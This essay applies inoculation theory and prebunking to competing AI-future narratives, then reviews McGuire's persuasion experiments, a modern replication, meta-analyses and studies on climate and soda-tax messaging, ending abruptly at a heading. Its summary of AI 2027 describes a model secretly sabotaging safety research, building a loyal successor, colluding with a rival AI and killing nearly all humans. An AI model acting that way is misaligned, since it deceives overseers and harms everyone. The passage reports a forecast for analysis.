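# Inoculation and prebunking applied to rival AI futures

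## Rival stories about AI and the question of what is read first

According to inoculation theory, from social psychology, people who have already met a weakened argument together with a reply to it are harder to persuade with the full-strength version. The American psychologist William McGuire published the first experiments on this idea in 1961. The name comes from medicine, where a weakened germ prepares the body for a dangerous one. Researchers have since applied the idea to misinformation under the name prebunking, which means warning people in advance about a false claim or a manipulation technique.

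Much of the public argument about advanced AI now takes the form of stories. Some are takeover narratives, detailed stories or forecasts in which AI systems escape human control and gain decisive power. Others are counter-scenarios, written in reply to a takeover narrative, in which events go differently. Few people read both on the same day, which raises the question of whether the one they read first changes how they respond to the other.

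### *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*

*AI 2027* is probably the most widely read takeover narrative of recent years. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, put it online on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) offered it as their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive and what would follow. The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited the site in its first few weeks. By the summer of 2026, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with the lead author for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the readership in the millions, including US Vice President JD Vance.

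*AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he published a forecast of the next five years that got a fair amount right, including export controls on AI chips. He wrote the content of *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They worked forward one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits him with the fun parts. *AI 2027* is therefore both a forecast and a story, and either might move a reader.

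The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to do AI research, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies get better at some safety research, as if the model had been quietly sabotaging that work. Someone leaks the staff's memo about these signs to the press. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival two months behind.

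Here the AI Futures Project's story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the successor strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and by 2029 most people believe all has gone well. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches isolated copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another, shuts the model down and builds weaker ones whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and grows rich, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials ends up controlling the AIs. The story leaves open whether the committee ever gives that power back.

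The slowdown ending is the more hopeful of the two, but it isn't a counter-scenario, because the same people wrote it from the same premises, and superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every mental task) still arrives within months. They also didn't mean it as advice, stating that their aim was predictive accuracy and that they did not endorse many of the choices in either branch.

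Kokotajlo and colleagues offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $100 for finding an error. In the print edition, they wrote that they wanted more such work, "especially from people who disagree with us".

AI 2027 has carried a note about its title since 22 November 2025. In it, the authors said they did not know when anyone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. When they published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later.

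The gap between mode and median affects what a reader should take from any detailed story. In its early reply to critics, the AI Futures Project gave the example of three shocks that could each delay AI: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. Suppose each has a 30% chance. None is likely, so a story built from the most likely event at every step leaves out all three. But if the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the most likely single path can still be unlikely. A reader who finished *AI 2027* sure that AGI would come in 2027 took away more than it claimed, and a critic who mocks it for promising AGI that year is attacking a less defensible claim than the actual forecast.

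On 9 July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, which describes what its six authors think should happen. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Companies make their AI research public, dozens of firms catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is not built until 2040. The AI Futures Project said at the launch that it would have come in 2030 without the deal. The countries also arrange for new data centres to be destroyed if the agreement collapses, so that nobody can restart the race with more chips. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He told Axios' *First look* (2026) that a good course of action was still worth recommending to an audience that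 probably won't listen.

*AI 2040* adds a recommendation to the earlier prediction and mixes the two. It describes a deal the authors want, along with the consequences they would expect from it. This makes readers' reactions harder to study, because a person could finish *AI 2040* with new views about what governments should do and the same view of what they will do. The authors also still expect humans to lose control if the race continues, as *AI 2027* warned, so *AI 2040* shows readers a way to avoid a takeover but gives them no argument against the takeover narrative.

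### Why people write counter-scenarios

Some people write rival scenarios to test their own thinking. Writing down, year by year, what will happen instead is much harder than saying that a forecast is wrong, and the attempt tends to expose steps the writer had skipped. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, makes this case for policy proposals. Most of them stay abstract, which hides their difficulties, and Larsen would like to see many competing concrete scenarios. Kokotajlo's team made a similar point about prediction, arguing that if both sides commit themselves publicly, people can check years later who was right. Its blog has since published variations on its own story, such as the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind. Others write for officials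 who must decide something now, as Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) did in *Advanced AI*, which laid out five futures. Some surely also write to persuade, because a critic who answers a vivid story with a list of objections leaves the reader with only one future to picture.

The main opposing expectation is that AI will spread slowly, as other technologies have. On this view, firms take years to reorganise around a new tool, customers and regulators delay its adoption, and people notice mistakes in time to correct them. This differs from the claim that AI will stop improving. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the five futures, describes that possibility in "Plateau", where AI hits technical limits and settles into useful but narrow work. Someone who expects slow spread can accept that AI will keep improving and still doubt that the world will change quickly.

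This view and *AI 2027* disagree less than they seem to. In *AI 2027* the decisive acceleration happens inside one company, before most of the economy has adopted AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would not by itself prevent it. The writer Anton Leicht objected that companies need successful products in the meantime to keep attracting investment. The *AI 2027* team replied that the acceleration would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations would satisfy investors for that long. A counter-scenario that only shows hospitals and law firms adopting AI slowly does not address this argument.

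### Two directions

In persuasion research, an attack message is a persuasive text that a person is meant to resist, and a defence is whatever the person read beforehand to help them resist it. Inoculation is a defence that presents a weakened opposing argument along with its refutation. Even a sound argument is an attack message if it comes second and opposes what the reader believes.

Either kind of AI story can be the defence or the attack message, depending on which is read first. If someone reads a counter-scenario that describes and answers the takeover story, then opens *AI 2027*, the counter-scenario is the defence and *AI 2027* is the attack message. The roles are reversed for someone who reads *AI 2027* first and its critics afterwards. If inoculation theory works in the first case, there is no obvious psychological reason why it should fail in the second. People who find one order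 educational and the other sinister need a reason based on which text is closer to the truth.

Many people probably read *AI 2027* before any criticism of it. Manuel, who posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, suggested sharing it especially with sceptics and people new to the subject, and also asked for good critiques. The prize for alternatives is also aimed at people who already know the original. But many others must have first heard of *AI 2027* from a column arguing that it was silly.

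Some passages in *AI 2027* could work as a defence against its critics, whether or not they were meant to. The print edition raises the charge of hype in its first paragraph and rejects it. A box on persuasion raises the objection that text on a screen couldn't make anyone betray their country, then explains that the plot needs nothing so dramatic. In the race ending, the years before the catastrophe look wonderful, and the people who gave warnings have become a joke. A reader who absorbs that has an answer ready for any critic who points out that nothing terrible has happened yet. A counter-scenario can do the same from the other side, for example by telling readers early on that people who predict catastrophe always have an excuse when it doesn't happen.

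"Inoculation" here always concerns the minds of human readers. Apart from the metaphor, it has nothing important in common with inoculation prompting, a method in which AI developers instruct a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave later without the instruction.

### Four effects on a reader

Asking whether reading the counter-scenario first works is only useful once someone defines "works." At least four different things could happen, and people often confuse them. The readers below are invented, as are the probabilities they give to an AI takeover by 2040.

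The simplest effect is a changed belief. Marta, a schoolteacher, starts at 5%, rises to 20% after reading *AI 2027*, and drops to 6% a week later after reading a critic. Both texts persuaded her, but the first did not make her more resistant to the second.

Resistance to later change is harder to see. Owen, a nurse, starts at 10%, reads a counter-scenario and stays at 10%, so that anyone checking on him at this point would conclude that it had no effect. Then he reads *AI 2027* and moves to 14%. Similar people who skipped the counter-scenario go from 10% to 30%. Resistance is the difference between the two movements:

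resistance = (30 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 16 percentage points.

Showing this requires the comparison group, because Owen alone might just be stubborn. It also requires a measurement between the two texts. Suppose the counter-scenario had lowered him to 4% and *AI 2027* had then raised him to 24%. He would still finish below the others, but *AI 2027* would have moved him by the same 20 points as it moved them. His resistance would be zero, and the final gap would be due to ordinary persuasion by the first text. An experiment that measures only final beliefs can't distinguish resistance from ordinary persuasion.

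The third effect is that groups that already disagree move further apart, which no single reader can show. Leila, a software engineer, works among people who mostly share her estimate of 40%. Her brother and his friends are at 20%. After everyone reads the same two texts, Leila's group goes to 50% and her brother's to 10%. If the groups are the same size, the average is 30% before and after, so a study that reported only the average would miss that the gap had doubled from 20 points to 40.

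Reading both sides may also make a reader's judgment more accurate, which has to be checked against an outside standard, such as what later happens. Forecasters often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. For example, Kenji, a retired accountant, might give 50% to each of ten dated predictions taken from both kinds of story, for an average score of 0.25. If, after reading the two sides, he gives 80% to the predictions that later come true and 20% to those that don't, his average score improves to 0.04. This can happen even if his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover stays the same.

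Most people would say accuracy is what they care about, and the other three effects do not guarantee it. The same 16 points of resistance protected Owen from an error if *AI 2027* is badly wrong, but kept him from learning something important if it is broadly right.

No one can yet score a forecast about AI takeover by 2040, but some forecasts give earlier dates for steps that would lead to it. *AI 2027* forecasts a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, meaning an AI that does the best human programmer's part of AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Diego Basch, a sceptic, has bet the AI Futures Project $100 at even odds that no such system will exist by the end of 2028. Until the larger forecasts can be scored, a study of readers has to measure their accuracy on narrower claims like this one, or test how well they tell good arguments from bad ones.

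## What an inoculation is, and the experiments that began the theory

During the Second World War, the US Army asked a team of psychologists how to stop soldiers from assuming that the war would end soon. The team compared messages that argued only that the war would be long with messages that also discussed reasons it might be short. Two psychologists, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis, extended this work in 1953 and found that people who had heard both sides resisted later propaganda better than people who had heard only one. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), a master's thesis that reviews the early experiments, traces the study of resistance to this work.

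A two-sided message gives people both reasons for what they believe and answers to the reasons against it, and either might explain the result. McGuire set out to separate their effects in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961).

### The parts of an inoculation

One belief McGuire worked with was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. To inoculate a person who holds it, a writer admits that people sometimes attack the belief, raises an objection (for example, that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities) and then spends a paragraph explaining why the objection fails. The objection is weak because it is much shorter than the reply. In another paper in the series, McGuire described the right dose as one that rouses the believer's defences without defeating them.

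An inoculation presents an objection and refutes it. In theory, it should also create threat, which is the reader's recognition that their belief may be attacked and could give way. *Sixty Years Later* (2023), by Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, describes two ways to create threat. A writer can announce that an attack is coming, or can present a counterargument without warning to someone who has never encountered one. *Inoculation theory* (2024), a review of the field, still lists threat and refutation as the traditional components, though researchers now study others as well, including emotions.

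A supportive defence gives only reasons for the belief, with no hint that anyone disagrees. In McGuire's defence of yearly check-ups, the reasons were that they catch illness early, when it is easier to cure, and that they reduce epidemics.

A bare warning tells people only that someone will try to change their minds. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and forearmed*, note that a warning that names the topic and the position can make people either more resistant or more susceptible. They also cite Benoit's earlier analysis of 12 studies, in which the same message persuaded warned people less than unwarned ones. Bare warnings can therefore reduce persuasion, but they don't give people answers to the message. For example, someone who tells a friend only that *AI 2027* is scaremongering gives the friend no reply to anything in it.

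Warnings and refutations overlap. In a 1962 experiment, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis added a warning to each type of defence. According to Vinson, belief after the attack averaged 11.67 on a 15-point scale with the warning and 10.93 without it, and the whole gain came from people who had read a supportive defence. This makes sense if people who read a refutation had already learned from it that the belief had opponents. Readers of the supportive defence learned this from the warning, which gave them a reason to take the defence seriously.

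### Beliefs that nobody attacks

McGuire started from the idea that people tend to protect their beliefs more by avoiding opposing arguments, a habit psychologists call selective exposure, than by building up supporting ones. A person who does this for years ends up very confident in their beliefs but very easy to persuade out of them, like a child raised in a germ-free house who looks healthy but has no immunity.

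A supportive defence should therefore do little for such a person, who already thinks the belief is obvious and has no motive to study more reasons for it. An objection presented with its refutation should do more, because the objection comes as a shock.

To test this, McGuire needed beliefs that people held firmly and had almost never heard anyone dispute. He called them cultural truisms, and after much pretesting he found them in the area of health. At least 75% of the students he tested marked 15 on the 15-point scale for beliefs like the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. Because nearly everyone starts near the top of the scale, truisms also leave plenty of room for an attack to lower belief and for a defence to help.

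There is some direct evidence that people can't defend truisms. In another 1961 experiment, McGuire and Papageorgis asked some students to write their own defences. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, reports that about half of those without an outline produced at most one argument. Students with an outline mostly reworded it.

Foster concluded from a pilot study that McGuire might be underestimating people. She gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements, only some of which were truisms, and they wrote about as many arguments against the truisms as against the rest. But thinking of an objection to brushing one's teeth is a different skill from answering one, and McGuire's theory requires people to be bad only at answering. Some of the students also moved towards the objections they had just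 written, which is roughly what McGuire would have expected.

McGuire was cautious about extending his results beyond truisms. People who hold a controversial belief already know that others reject it, so he expected supportive defences to work better for them than they had in his experiments.

### The experiment of 1961

The 168 participants were students in the introductory psychology course at the University of Illinois. Each attended one two-hour session, which McGuire presented as work on a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. They had five minutes with each passage and had to underline the crucial clause in every paragraph, which made them read closely and helped hide the study's purpose.

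The four beliefs were that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, that penicillin had almost always been of great benefit, that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, and that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Every student gave opinions on all four, and for each belief read a different combination of passages: a defence and an attack, only one of these, or neither.

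Each passage ran to about 600 words. The attacks said that modern research was beginning to show the belief was mistaken, and developed two counterarguments in detail. McGuire wrote two versions of each attack, with different counterarguments. In one attack on yearly check-ups, these were that check-ups would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation among doctors. In the other, they were that check-ups would encourage hypochondria and that people with symptoms would put off seeing a doctor until their next scheduled visit. A student who had read a refutation of one pair could then face an attack using either the same arguments or novel ones, which the defence hadn't answered.

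Students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.44 on average, where 15 meant full agreement. Students who read only an attack rated it 9.94. The attack alone therefore cost 2.50 points, and the share of that loss which a defence prevented is

share prevented = (final belief − 9.94) ÷ 2.50.

This gives (12.16 − 9.94) ÷ 2.50, or about 89%, for a refutational defence followed by an attack on the same arguments. McGuire also ran every combination in reverse, with the attack before the defence.

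| Defence | Arguments in the attack | Final belief, defence first | Share of loss prevented | Final belief, attack first | Share of loss undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refutational | Same | 12.16 | 89% | 12.31 | 95% |
| Refutational | Novel | 9.96 | 1% | 9.62 | −13% |
| Supportive | Novel | 10.54 | 24% | 10.42 | 19% |
| Both | Same | 11.51 | 63% | 12.19 | 90% |
| Both | Novel | 11.25 | 52% | 11.66 | 69% |

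The refutational defence worked almost perfectly when the attack repeated the arguments it had answered, but not at all when the attack used different ones. The supportive defence's 24% was small enough to be chance. Yet adding the supportive text to the refutational one raised protection against novel arguments from about 1% to 52%. McGuire's explanation was that readers learn from the refutation that their belief is vulnerable, which motivates them to look for support, and they find it in the supportive text.

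These shares compare only final beliefs, and some other results complicate them. Without an attack, students who read a supportive defence rose to 13.48, while those who read a refutational defence were at 11.30, more than a point below those who had read nothing. Another measure of resistance is how far an attack moves people. The novel attack lowered belief by 1.34 points (11.30 to 9.96) among readers of the refutational defence, 2.50 among people with no defence, and 2.94 among readers of the supportive defence. By this measure, the refutational defence gave some protection, and the supportive defence did worse than no defence.

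The 11.30 figure is hard to trust, though. Students who read the same defence and then an attack on the same arguments averaged 12.16, and the attack is unlikely to have raised their belief. Some of the averages come from as few as 24 ratings. If the true figure was nearer 12.44, resistance to novel arguments was close to zero, as McGuire concluded.

Defences worked about as well before the attack as after it. McGuire had expected them to work better afterwards, because a strong attack best shows people that a truism is vulnerable. When students read both defences, the average was somewhat higher if the attack came first (11.93 against 11.40), but chance could account for the difference. He suspected that order matters less when everything happens within one session, and later research has looked at longer intervals.

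At the end, McGuire told the students that he had written the passages as propaganda, without necessarily considering the evidence, and that they should give them no special weight. Health services have since stopped giving healthy people yearly chest X-rays, so any student who left the experiment strongly resistant to arguments against the practice was resistant to what became ordinary medical advice.

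### Arguments the defence never mentioned

The result for novel arguments matters a great deal for AI scenarios because they are so long. No counter-scenario can answer every argument in *AI 2027*, let alone those in takeover narratives that nobody has written yet, and no takeover narrative can answer every criticism in advance. If a refutation protects people only against the arguments it covers, readers will be unprotected against many others.

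Two other studies from the same period, one by McGuire alone and one by Papageorgis and McGuire, did find protection against novel arguments. In one of them, the attack came a week after the defence. Vinson reports that belief started at 13.23 and fell to 5.73 after an attack alone, but only to 8.70 among people who had first read a refutation of different arguments. The refutation therefore prevented about 40% of the loss, compared with 1% in the experiment above. This protection didn't differ significantly from the protection against arguments that had been refuted beforehand.

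McGuire attributed the conflict to the delay between defence and attack. The attack came within minutes of the defence in the 168-student experiment, but two days or a week later in the studies that found protection. He proposed that a refutation makes people want to find further support for their belief, but that they need time because they are out of practice. If they wait too long they lose interest, so protection against novel arguments should first grow and then fade.

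A 1962 experiment supported the first half of this. Resistance to novel arguments was greater two days after the defence than immediately after it. Protection against arguments the defence had answered held up for two days but had fallen significantly by the seventh. This also fits the theory, because answers are most useful while people still remember them.

Another of McGuire's experiments compared reading a refutation with having to write one. Reading worked better against the arguments that had already been refuted, presumably because the printed answers were better than the students' own. Writing worked better against new arguments, as one would expect if people who have struggled to answer an objection keep thinking about it afterwards.

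What people did during the delay is much less clear. In the one-week study, people who had read a refutation listed slightly more arguments of their own against the attack, and judges rated those arguments slightly higher, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The judges, who were high school teachers, also had no training for the task.

The result was clearer on another measure in the same study, participants' ratings of how credible the attack's arguments were, on a scale with a maximum of 70. People who had read no defence rated them 53.69. People who had read a refutation of those arguments rated them 45.20, and people who had read a refutation of *other* arguments gave a similar rating. So the defence made readers think less of arguments it had never discussed. They may have thought of good replies during the week. Or they may have picked up the general idea that people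 who attack this belief are wrong, which requires no thought and would protect a false belief just as well.

The delay explanation is also uncertain. Vinson describes a later experiment by McGuire, again with no gap between defence and attack, in which refuting other arguments reduced the attack's effect by 30%. The attack was so weak that this protection wasn't statistically significant, but 30% is still well above 1%. The safest reading is that immediate protection against novel arguments is small and may increase over a few days. On McGuire's account, someone who reads a counter-scenario and opens *AI 2027* the same evening has answers only to the points the counter-scenario raised, but might think of others if they wait a few days.

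### Repeating the first experiment after sixty years

Fransen and colleagues repeated a different 1961 experiment, in which McGuire and Papageorgis compared refutational and supportive defences with a two-day gap before the attack. Vinson reports that in the original, belief stood at 12.62 with no attack and 6.64 after an attack alone. When a supportive defence preceded the attack, belief fell to 7.39, and when a refutational defence did, it fell to about 10.3. The refutational defence thus prevented around 60% of the loss. The attack used only arguments that this defence had already answered, so a replication can't settle the dispute about novel arguments.

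The replication took place online, with students from three Dutch universities. In the first part, each student read an inoculation, a supportive defence or nothing, and then rated two truisms. These were McGuire's claim about penicillin, reworded to cover antibiotics, and a new claim that investing in education is very important. Two to seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both truisms and rated them again. Fransen's team used McGuire's original antibiotics texts, which he had deposited with an archive in Washington.

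Averaged over the two truisms, the results were as follows.

| Group | Belief after the defence | Belief after the attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive defence | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Inoculation | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

The inoculated group lost 37% less (0.82 points) than the group with no defence. Fransen and colleagues give effect sizes as Cohen's *f*, which for two groups of equal size is half the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The advantage of inoculation was *f* = .21 over no defence and *f* = .26 over the supportive defence. Their conservative estimates for the original experiment were .43 and .34. The effect is real, but the advantage over no defence was about half as large as in 1961.

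Because this study measured belief between the defence and the attack, it can separate resistance from the direct effect of the defence. This makes inoculation look slightly less effective. The inoculated group was 0.22 points below the group with no defence before anyone read an attack, and it finished 0.60 above. On education alone, inoculation cut the drop from 3.04 points to 1.74, but nearly half of that advantage existed because the inoculated students started 0.61 points lower. Reading objections to a belief, even with answers attached, may weaken the belief at first, although across both truisms the starting gap between these two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

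On antibiotics, inoculated students lost 1.06 points and students with no defence lost 1.40, a difference that wasn't significant. Fransen and colleagues suggest that texts more than sixty years old may no longer convince anyone. The clear advantage of inoculation over no defence therefore comes from the truism about education, which they had added themselves.

They also dropped 188 people who scored below 10 on either truism, about 18% of those who had completed the first part and taken it only once. This was reasonable because the theory is about protecting beliefs people already hold. But since the ratings came after the defence, the rule could also have removed students whose ratings the defence itself had lowered. The three final groups were similar in size (233 inoculated, 234 supportive and 212 with no defence), so there is no sign that inoculation pushed unusually many people below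 the cutoff. Other students dropped out or were excluded for taking part more than once, leaving 679 of the 1,331 who began.

Fransen's team found more doubters than they expected. In their pilot test, none of McGuire's original truisms reached an average of 13, and some scored as low as 6.25. Vinson had noticed the change in 1978, when only a quarter of the ratings he collected were at the maximum. Beliefs that no one attacks seem to have become harder to find, and most people who use inoculation theory today apply it to beliefs that someone already disputes.

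### The studies taken together

Banas and Rains (2010), in *A Meta-analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory*, combined 54 tests from the decades after McGuire. They excluded McGuire's own experiments because his papers reported too few statistics. Fransen and colleagues, who used the meta-analysis to plan their replication, report that inoculation's average advantage was about *f* = .21 over no defence and .11 over a supportive defence.

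If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen inoculated person will show more resistance than a randomly chosen person with no defence about 62% of the time. Against someone who read a supportive defence, the figure is about 56%, where 50% would mean no difference. These are respectable effects for a single short text, but they are far weaker than the immunity the medical comparison suggests.

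Banas and Rains found no significant difference in protection between inoculations that refuted the arguments used in the attack and inoculations that refuted other arguments. The two kinds may still differ, since the studies may have been too few or too varied to show a difference. But the result suggests that the total lack of protection against novel arguments in the 168-student experiment was an exception, perhaps because the students read the attack straight away.

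Banas and Rains found about the same resistance whether the attack followed immediately or after a moderate delay, with a decline after two weeks. McGuire had expected protection to build up before it faded. If the decline also holds for AI scenarios, a counter-scenario that someone read in the spring will do little to protect them when they come across a takeover narrative in the autumn.

Only about half of the studies in the meta-analysis compared inoculation with a supportive defence, which was McGuire's central comparison. Fransen and colleagues point out that many studies in this literature measured belief only once, after the attack, so they can't separate resistance from ordinary persuasion.

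The evidence on threat is the weakest. McGuire's own experiments gave it some support. In 1962 a warning made the supportive defence more effective, and in a later study a high level of threat produced more resistance than a low one. But Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance as threat rose. Researchers may have been measuring the wrong thing, such as how anxious people felt instead of how motivated they were to defend their belief, which is what threat means in the theory. If threat doesn't increase resistance, inoculation could still protect people against the arguments it refutes, because they would remember the answers. But it would be much harder to explain why it also protects them against arguments they have never seen refuted.

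## Inoculation when people already disagree

McGuire's truisms were beliefs that nearly everyone held, so almost every reader had a belief for a defence to protect. By contrast, some people think AI takeover is likely before they open *AI 2027*, some think it absurd, and many have never considered it. Any text that defends one view will also reach people who hold the opposite view, and they will agree with the later "attack".

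Wood and Quinn found that when a topic matters to people and affects them soon, they respond to a warning by bolstering their existing views on their own. Someone who doubts the takeover story and is warned to expect alarmists will probably strengthen that doubt. The same warning may lead a worried reader to defend their worry, because the warning itself threatens what they believe.

### Protecting a belief and changing one

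In 2020, the communication scholar Josh Compton borrowed a distinction from medicine to deal with this. Prophylactic, or protective, inoculation aims to keep people from adopting an unwanted view, while therapeutic inoculation aims to weaken or reverse the view in people who already hold it. The same text can serve either purpose, depending on who reads it.

The usual evidence that one text can inoculate both supporters and opponents is a 2007 experiment by M. L. Wood (not the Wood of Wood and Quinn). Wood used a single text, which raised and answered worries about the health and environmental risks of genetically engineered crops. A later attack on the technology had less effect on people who had read this text, whether they had started out in favour, neutral or opposed.

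"Resistance" is an odd word for the opponents' response, though, because the attack didn't threaten anything they believed. Either a message that agreed with them encouraged them less than usual, or the inoculation had already persuaded them a little. The second would be ordinary persuasion by a two-sided text, which can be explained without inoculation theory.

Other studies have found that the effect of inoculation depends heavily on the reader's existing attitude. Eschmann and co-authors (2022) tested messages about Covid-19 vaccines on 540 unvaccinated American adults. An inoculation against specific misinformation protected only people who already viewed the vaccines favourably, and it appeared to do some harm among people who didn't. A more generic inoculation helped both groups, but its benefit to opponents disappeared when they also saw a message debunking the misinformation. Einwiller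 and Johar (2013) similarly found that the effect of inoculating consumers against false accusations about an electronics discounter depended on how strongly they identified with the company.

### Climate change and the petition

The best-known test of inoculation on a politically divided topic is in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017). The researchers recruited 2,167 people through Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing climate change, read one of several combinations of messages, and then estimated the percentage again.

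One message was a pie chart stating that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The attack message was a real petition. Its website says more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement that there is no evidence of coming catastrophic warming. The researchers chose it because 1,000 Americans in an earlier survey had found the claim that scientists disagree the most familiar and most convincing of six common sceptical arguments. According to Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate misinformation, the petition was the most shared climate article of 2016.

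The general inoculation warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, and repeated that there is almost no disagreement. The detailed version also refuted the petition by pointing out that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate or atmospheric science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

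The table gives the average change in people's estimates, in percentage points.

| Messages, in order | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% message only | +19.7 | +15.8 | +19.1 | +23.0 |
| Petition only | −9.0 | −9.1 | −8.5 | −9.0 |
| 97% message, petition | −0.5 | +0.6 | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| 97% message, general inoculation, petition | +6.5 | +4.5 | +7.0 | +6.9 |
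| 97% message, detailed inoculation, petition | +12.7 | +11.1 | +12.8 | +10.8 |

The petition eliminated the effect of the 97% message. With the general inoculation, a third of the effect remained (6.5 of 19.7 points), and with the detailed one, about two-thirds remained.

Whether Republicans benefited less than Democrats depends on how the benefit is measured. After the detailed inoculation, Republicans kept 47% of the 97% message's effect and Democrats kept 70%. But Republicans who read the petition without an inoculation ended up 8 points below where they started, so the detailed inoculation made a larger difference for them, 18.8 points compared with 10.5 for Democrats. These estimates are imprecise because the 390 Republicans were spread over six groups. There is no sign that the inoculation backfired on the people most likely to reject it.

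The experiment has the same gap as many others in this field, because participants gave no estimate between the inoculation and the petition. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from hearing the 97% message again in different words. The inoculation also helped participants hold on to a fact they had learned only a few minutes earlier, which is quite different from protecting a position in a political argument. The messages had no notable effect on whether people thought climate change was happening, whether they blamed humans for it or how much they worried about it, and only the 97% message on its own slightly raised support for public action.

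In another 2017 experiment, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker explained the misleading technique behind a piece of climate misinformation before people saw it. People's political worldview then had less influence on whether they accepted it. Cook (2019), reviewing this research, wrote that climate misinformation mostly moves conservatives and has little or no effect on liberals. But in the petition-only row above, Democrats and Republicans both dropped 9 points. If misinformation does move one side more, a defence that works equally well for everyone will still narrow the gap between the two sides.

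Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. Maertens and colleagues repeated the petition experiment in 2020 and again found protection. Schmid-Petri and Bürger repeated the Cook experiment in 2022 and found almost none. In 2024 Spampatti and colleagues tried six inoculation strategies across 12 countries, and none significantly protected people's beliefs about climate change.

A smaller experiment, with 296 American adults, examined the role of existing attitudes. Three groups each read a different inoculation against fake experts: a plain explanation, a story about someone who spots the trick, or a story about someone who falls for it. A fourth group read about digital privacy. Everyone then saw a petition in which supposed climate scientists denied that humans cause climate change. None of the inoculations significantly changed how much people argued back, how credible they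 found the petition, whether they would share it or how far they believed climate misinformation. Existing attitudes made a large difference. On a seven-point scale of belief in misinformation, people concerned about climate change averaged 1.88, while those less concerned averaged 3.99.

The design can't quite support the conclusion that inoculation failed, even though the results seem to show it clearly. Every group saw the petition, so we can't tell whether it persuaded anyone, and if it didn't, inoculation had nothing to prevent. Several of the belief questions also concerned other claims, such as that governments use climate change as a pretext for raising taxes. With about 74 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The finding about prior attitudes is safer. One short text had much less influence than whatever had formed people's views over the preceding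 years.

### A soda tax, where neither side is simply false

Niederdeppe, Gollust and Barry (2014) tested inoculation on a proposed tax on sugary drinks. Whether the tax is a good idea depends partly on what people value, so researchers can't say which message is misinformation the way they can with climate change. This makes the experiment a closer match for rival AI futures than any experiment about petitions.

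They ran it online in 2012, when voters or legislators in eight US states were considering such taxes. The inoculations presented weakened arguments against a penny-per-ounce tax and refuted them with strong arguments in favour. According to Medical Xpress' *Like the flu shot, message inoculation won't last forever* (2014), some participants also read about soda companies' motives, and some got a warning that stronger anti-tax messages might follow.

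Immediately after reading an inoculation, people supported the tax more than the comparison group did. Seven days later, the researchers showed participants strong messages against the tax, and the advantage disappeared. A "booster" message in favour of the tax didn't prevent this.

So the inoculation changed people's views but didn't protect that change from attack. Some of the gain might have faded during the week anyway, but an inoculation is meant to leave people better off when the attack arrives, and this one didn't. Another experiment, on restricting the marketing of sugary drinks to young people, had a similar result. An inoculation that made people angry and ready to argue reduced the effect of opposing messages immediately, but not after a week.

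The information about motives deserves some suspicion. The claim that soda companies want to protect their profits may be true and useful, but it doesn't answer the argument that a tax is a bad idea. Anyone in the AI debate can appeal to motives in the same way. One side can say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, and the other can say that they play it down to avoid regulation. A reader who accepts either account has a reason to dismiss whole classes of argument without examining them.

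### The conspiracy film and metainoculation

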